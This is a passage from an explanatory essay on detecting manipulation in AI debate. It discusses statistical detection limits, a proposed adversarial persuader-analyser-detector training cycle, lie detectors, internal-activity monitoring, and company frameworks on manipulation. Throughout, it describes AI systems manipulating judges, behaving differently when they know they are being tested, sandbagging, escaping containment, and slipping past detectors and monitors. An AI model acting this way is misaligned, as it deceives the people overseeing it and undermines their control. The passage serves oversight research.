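Often developers will see only that a verdict was wrong, which could also be a judge's honest mistake. Human judges in the debates run by Khan's team were wrong 12% of the time. Suppose a new debater manipulates just enough judges to raise this to 13%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, developers would need about 17,000 debates with each debater. Running that many with trained judges who spend time on each case, as Khan's team did, would be very expensive.

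The calculation also assumes that the debater behaves in trials as it does in real use. A system that manipulates only when it thinks a debate is real could pass any number of trials. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats this ability as one sign of how close a model is to escaping human control. At the lowest of three levels, a model can, if prompted, understand that it is being evaluated, and may underperform when told to. At the second, it can reliably evade detection by a variety of tests, including programs that monitor its written reasoning. Models' awareness of being tested already makes good results hard to interpret, including the newer models' better behaviour in replays of the July 2026 incident.

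### Training systems to manipulate on purpose

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, has proposed looking for manipulative techniques before an AI system uses them in earnest. Software companies pay hackers to break into their products so that they can repair the weaknesses. Similarly, developers would train AI systems to manipulate people under controlled conditions. One version works like this:

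1. A "persuader" learns to convince volunteers of claims, some true and some false. The developers know which are which.
2. An "analyser" studies the conversations and describes the techniques that made people believe false claims. The descriptions have to be clear enough for a person to check whether a text uses the technique.
3. A "detector" learns to recognize these techniques and point them out to the volunteers.
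4. The persuader trains again on volunteers who have the detector's help, so it has to find new techniques. The cycle then repeats.

The developers keep the persuader contained and use the detector to check other systems. They can also teach judges the techniques and test whether this makes them harder to fool.

Davidson wants the detector to discourage techniques that work as well for falsehoods as for truths, such as flattery, and to leave alone those that mainly help the truth, such as giving a source that the listener can check. The cycle provides the numbers needed to tell the two kinds apart. Suppose one argument in ten supports a false claim, and persuaders use a certain technique three times as often when they are lying. Spotting that technique raises the chance that the claim is false from 10% to 25%, which is a good reason to look more closely, though not proof. Once judges have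 this information, a persuader with a true claim has an incentive to use techniques that a liar could not.

The persuader's success rate may be as valuable as the detector for finding the edge of the band. It shows how often a system trying hard can get people with the best available help to accept false claims. If the rate is too high, developers know that oversight has failed on that kind of question before they rely on oversight there. The exercise would also help with a problem Irving's team raised about debate, which is that honest debaters may forget how to expose lies if they never meet any.

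The obvious objection is that this creates the ability it is meant to guard against. One commenter on the proposal warned that it would give powerful techniques to people who shouldn't have them, from criminals to advertising executives. It may be impossible to teach people to resist a technique without teaching them how to use it, and later AI systems could learn it from the same lessons. The commenter compared the work to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. If developers did it at all, the commenter suggested, it might be best to record how hard the techniques were to find and then destroy the rest, which would preserve the measurement of the edge but not the detector.

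The persuader could also escape. Davidson hopes that training ordinary systems not to manipulate would leave them bad at it, so an escaped system would struggle to blackmail anyone. He concedes that this protection doesn't apply to a system trained to manipulate.

The persuader might never find the techniques that matter most. Davidson accepts that the worst manipulation may be too complicated, or too dependent on the situation, to describe in a way people can use. The commenter added that humans have probably evolved some resistance to deception by minds about as clever as their own. Discovering a technique to which people are very vulnerable would then take superhuman ability, so a persuader at today's level would not reveal it. Repeating the exercise with each new model would keep the detector at most one generation behind, but that would not help much if one generation can make a large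 difference.

A persuader could also hold back its best techniques, although it would lose reward for success by doing so. The approach therefore looks most useful against ordinary deception and familiar rhetorical tricks. That is still valuable if deception is the tighter limit on the band, as the experiments on steering people suggest.

### Lie detectors

A false statement can look exactly like a true one, so a plain lie is hard to detect from the text alone. A lie detector for AI systems instead looks for signs, often in the model's internal activity, that the model is saying something it has represented as false. Using one doesn't require knowing the truth about the subject.

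Cross-examination can serve the same purpose from the outside. Suppose a system says it wrote some code in an unusual way for speed, but the developers suspect it wanted to leave a security hole. They can give it the same task in a slightly altered program where the unusual code would create no hole. If it writes the code differently, its explanation was probably false. The same method could test a debater's explanation of why it chose one piece of evidence over another.

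OpenAI already monitors its models' internal activity, though mainly for misbehaviour other than manipulation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that check this activity at every token a model produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it covers. Misleading a judge might count as an attempt to defeat safeguards, but an investigator would have no forbidden network connection or missing file to find.

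False alarms are a problem for any detector of rare events. Suppose a debater manipulates one verdict in 1,000, and a detector catches 99% of those cases while wrongly flagging 1% of honest debates. In 100,000 debates, it would catch 99 of the 100 manipulated verdicts and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real. A reviewer would have to decide which ones, and might have to read the manipulative arguments to do so. But the reviewer would at least have a specific accusation to check, and would have 1,098 debates to review instead of 100,000.

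Using a detector in training can make the detector less reliable, because the system learns to avoid whatever the detector catches. The training may make the system honest or make its dishonesty harder to detect, as the filter did with Williams's booking chatbot.

Developers can keep one detector out of training and use it only to check the finished model. But if they keep training new versions until one passes, they are still selecting for models that the detector misses. Suppose the detector misses a manipulative model 10% of the time. If the developers try ten manipulative versions and the detector's misses are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass.

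Even a more accurate lie detector would also miss a debater that misleads through what it leaves out. A debater that praises Bali's beaches but omits the rainy season has said nothing it represents as false. The adversary in the game with two squares never lied either. To catch this kind of selection, a detector would have to identify what a listener would want to know, which is much closer to what an opposing debater does.

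### What developers and the UK's institute track

Companies have no agreed threshold for dangerous persuasion. OpenAI once rated its models for persuasion risk under its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent models had already reached "medium" risk when the company stopped these ratings in April 2025.

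OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion outside the framework. The company now handles it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The new framework tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI hadn't even kept persuasion among the risks it was still researching.

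Political persuasion arguably fails the last test, since it usually works slowly and people can change their minds again. Persuading a supervisor is different because one manipulated decision to release a dangerous system could be quick and irreversible.

Harmful manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists manipulation as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. It defines capability levels for the other three but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. Monitoring after release makes sense for influence campaigns, which involve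 many messages and accounts, but it is poorly suited to a system that could do its damage by persuading one developer before release.

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps it. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and this could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale. Google sets no numerical threshold for the level and describes it as exploratory.

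The framework does include something close to an early warning of the upper edge. Google sets "alert thresholds" below each critical level to flag a model that might reach that level before its next full assessment. When a model crosses one, experts assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. If they decide that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, they may raise the threshold. Raising it is reasonable when a test has proved too sensitive, but a company in a hurry could do so repeatedly, much as it could keep lowering *q* in a quantilizer.

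For oversight, the bigger limitation is that Google classes manipulation as misuse, in which people use a model to manipulate others. The extra deployment safeguards apply when a model at this level goes to outside users. Google doesn't require them for internal use or further development, and debate would take place largely inside the company. Google has a separate level, for stealth and situational awareness, that covers the danger of a model working against its own supervisors. A model reaches that level when the company can no longer rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Skill at persuading supervisors could contribute to that, but the definition concerns how well a model understands its surroundings and gets past basic oversight.

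The UK's AI Security Institute has put more effort into measuring the effects on people. In a December 2025 talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen described studies by the institute with nearly 100,000 participants. The studies cover deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking, which often occur together. For example, a system might lie to build rapport with someone, then use that rapport to persuade them.

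Gausen lists five ways to test for such influence, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

- checking whether a model refuses requests to manipulate people
- having it talk at length to a simulated user
- asking experts to provoke it into manipulation
- studying records of real conversations
- running randomized trials with people.

Most testing relies on the two cheapest methods, which developers can repeat for every model. These methods measure what a model writes, but a message's effect also depends on the reader, the situation and the amount of earlier contact. Gausen therefore regards randomized trials as the best standard. But a month-long trial is hard to fit between releases. OpenAI noted in 2025 that it was improving models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed automated tests to keep up.

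In one set of the institute's trials, 16,000 people played games of deception with AI systems. Participants had an incentive to keep information secret if their partner was an AI, yet the AI systems were better than humans at extracting it. This is more worrying for debate than most political experiments are, because the participants had a reason to be on guard. But a debate judge would also have help from the opposing debater. Repeating the games with an opposing debater and a system trained to win would come much closer to measuring the upper limit of AI manipulation than any company threshold does now.
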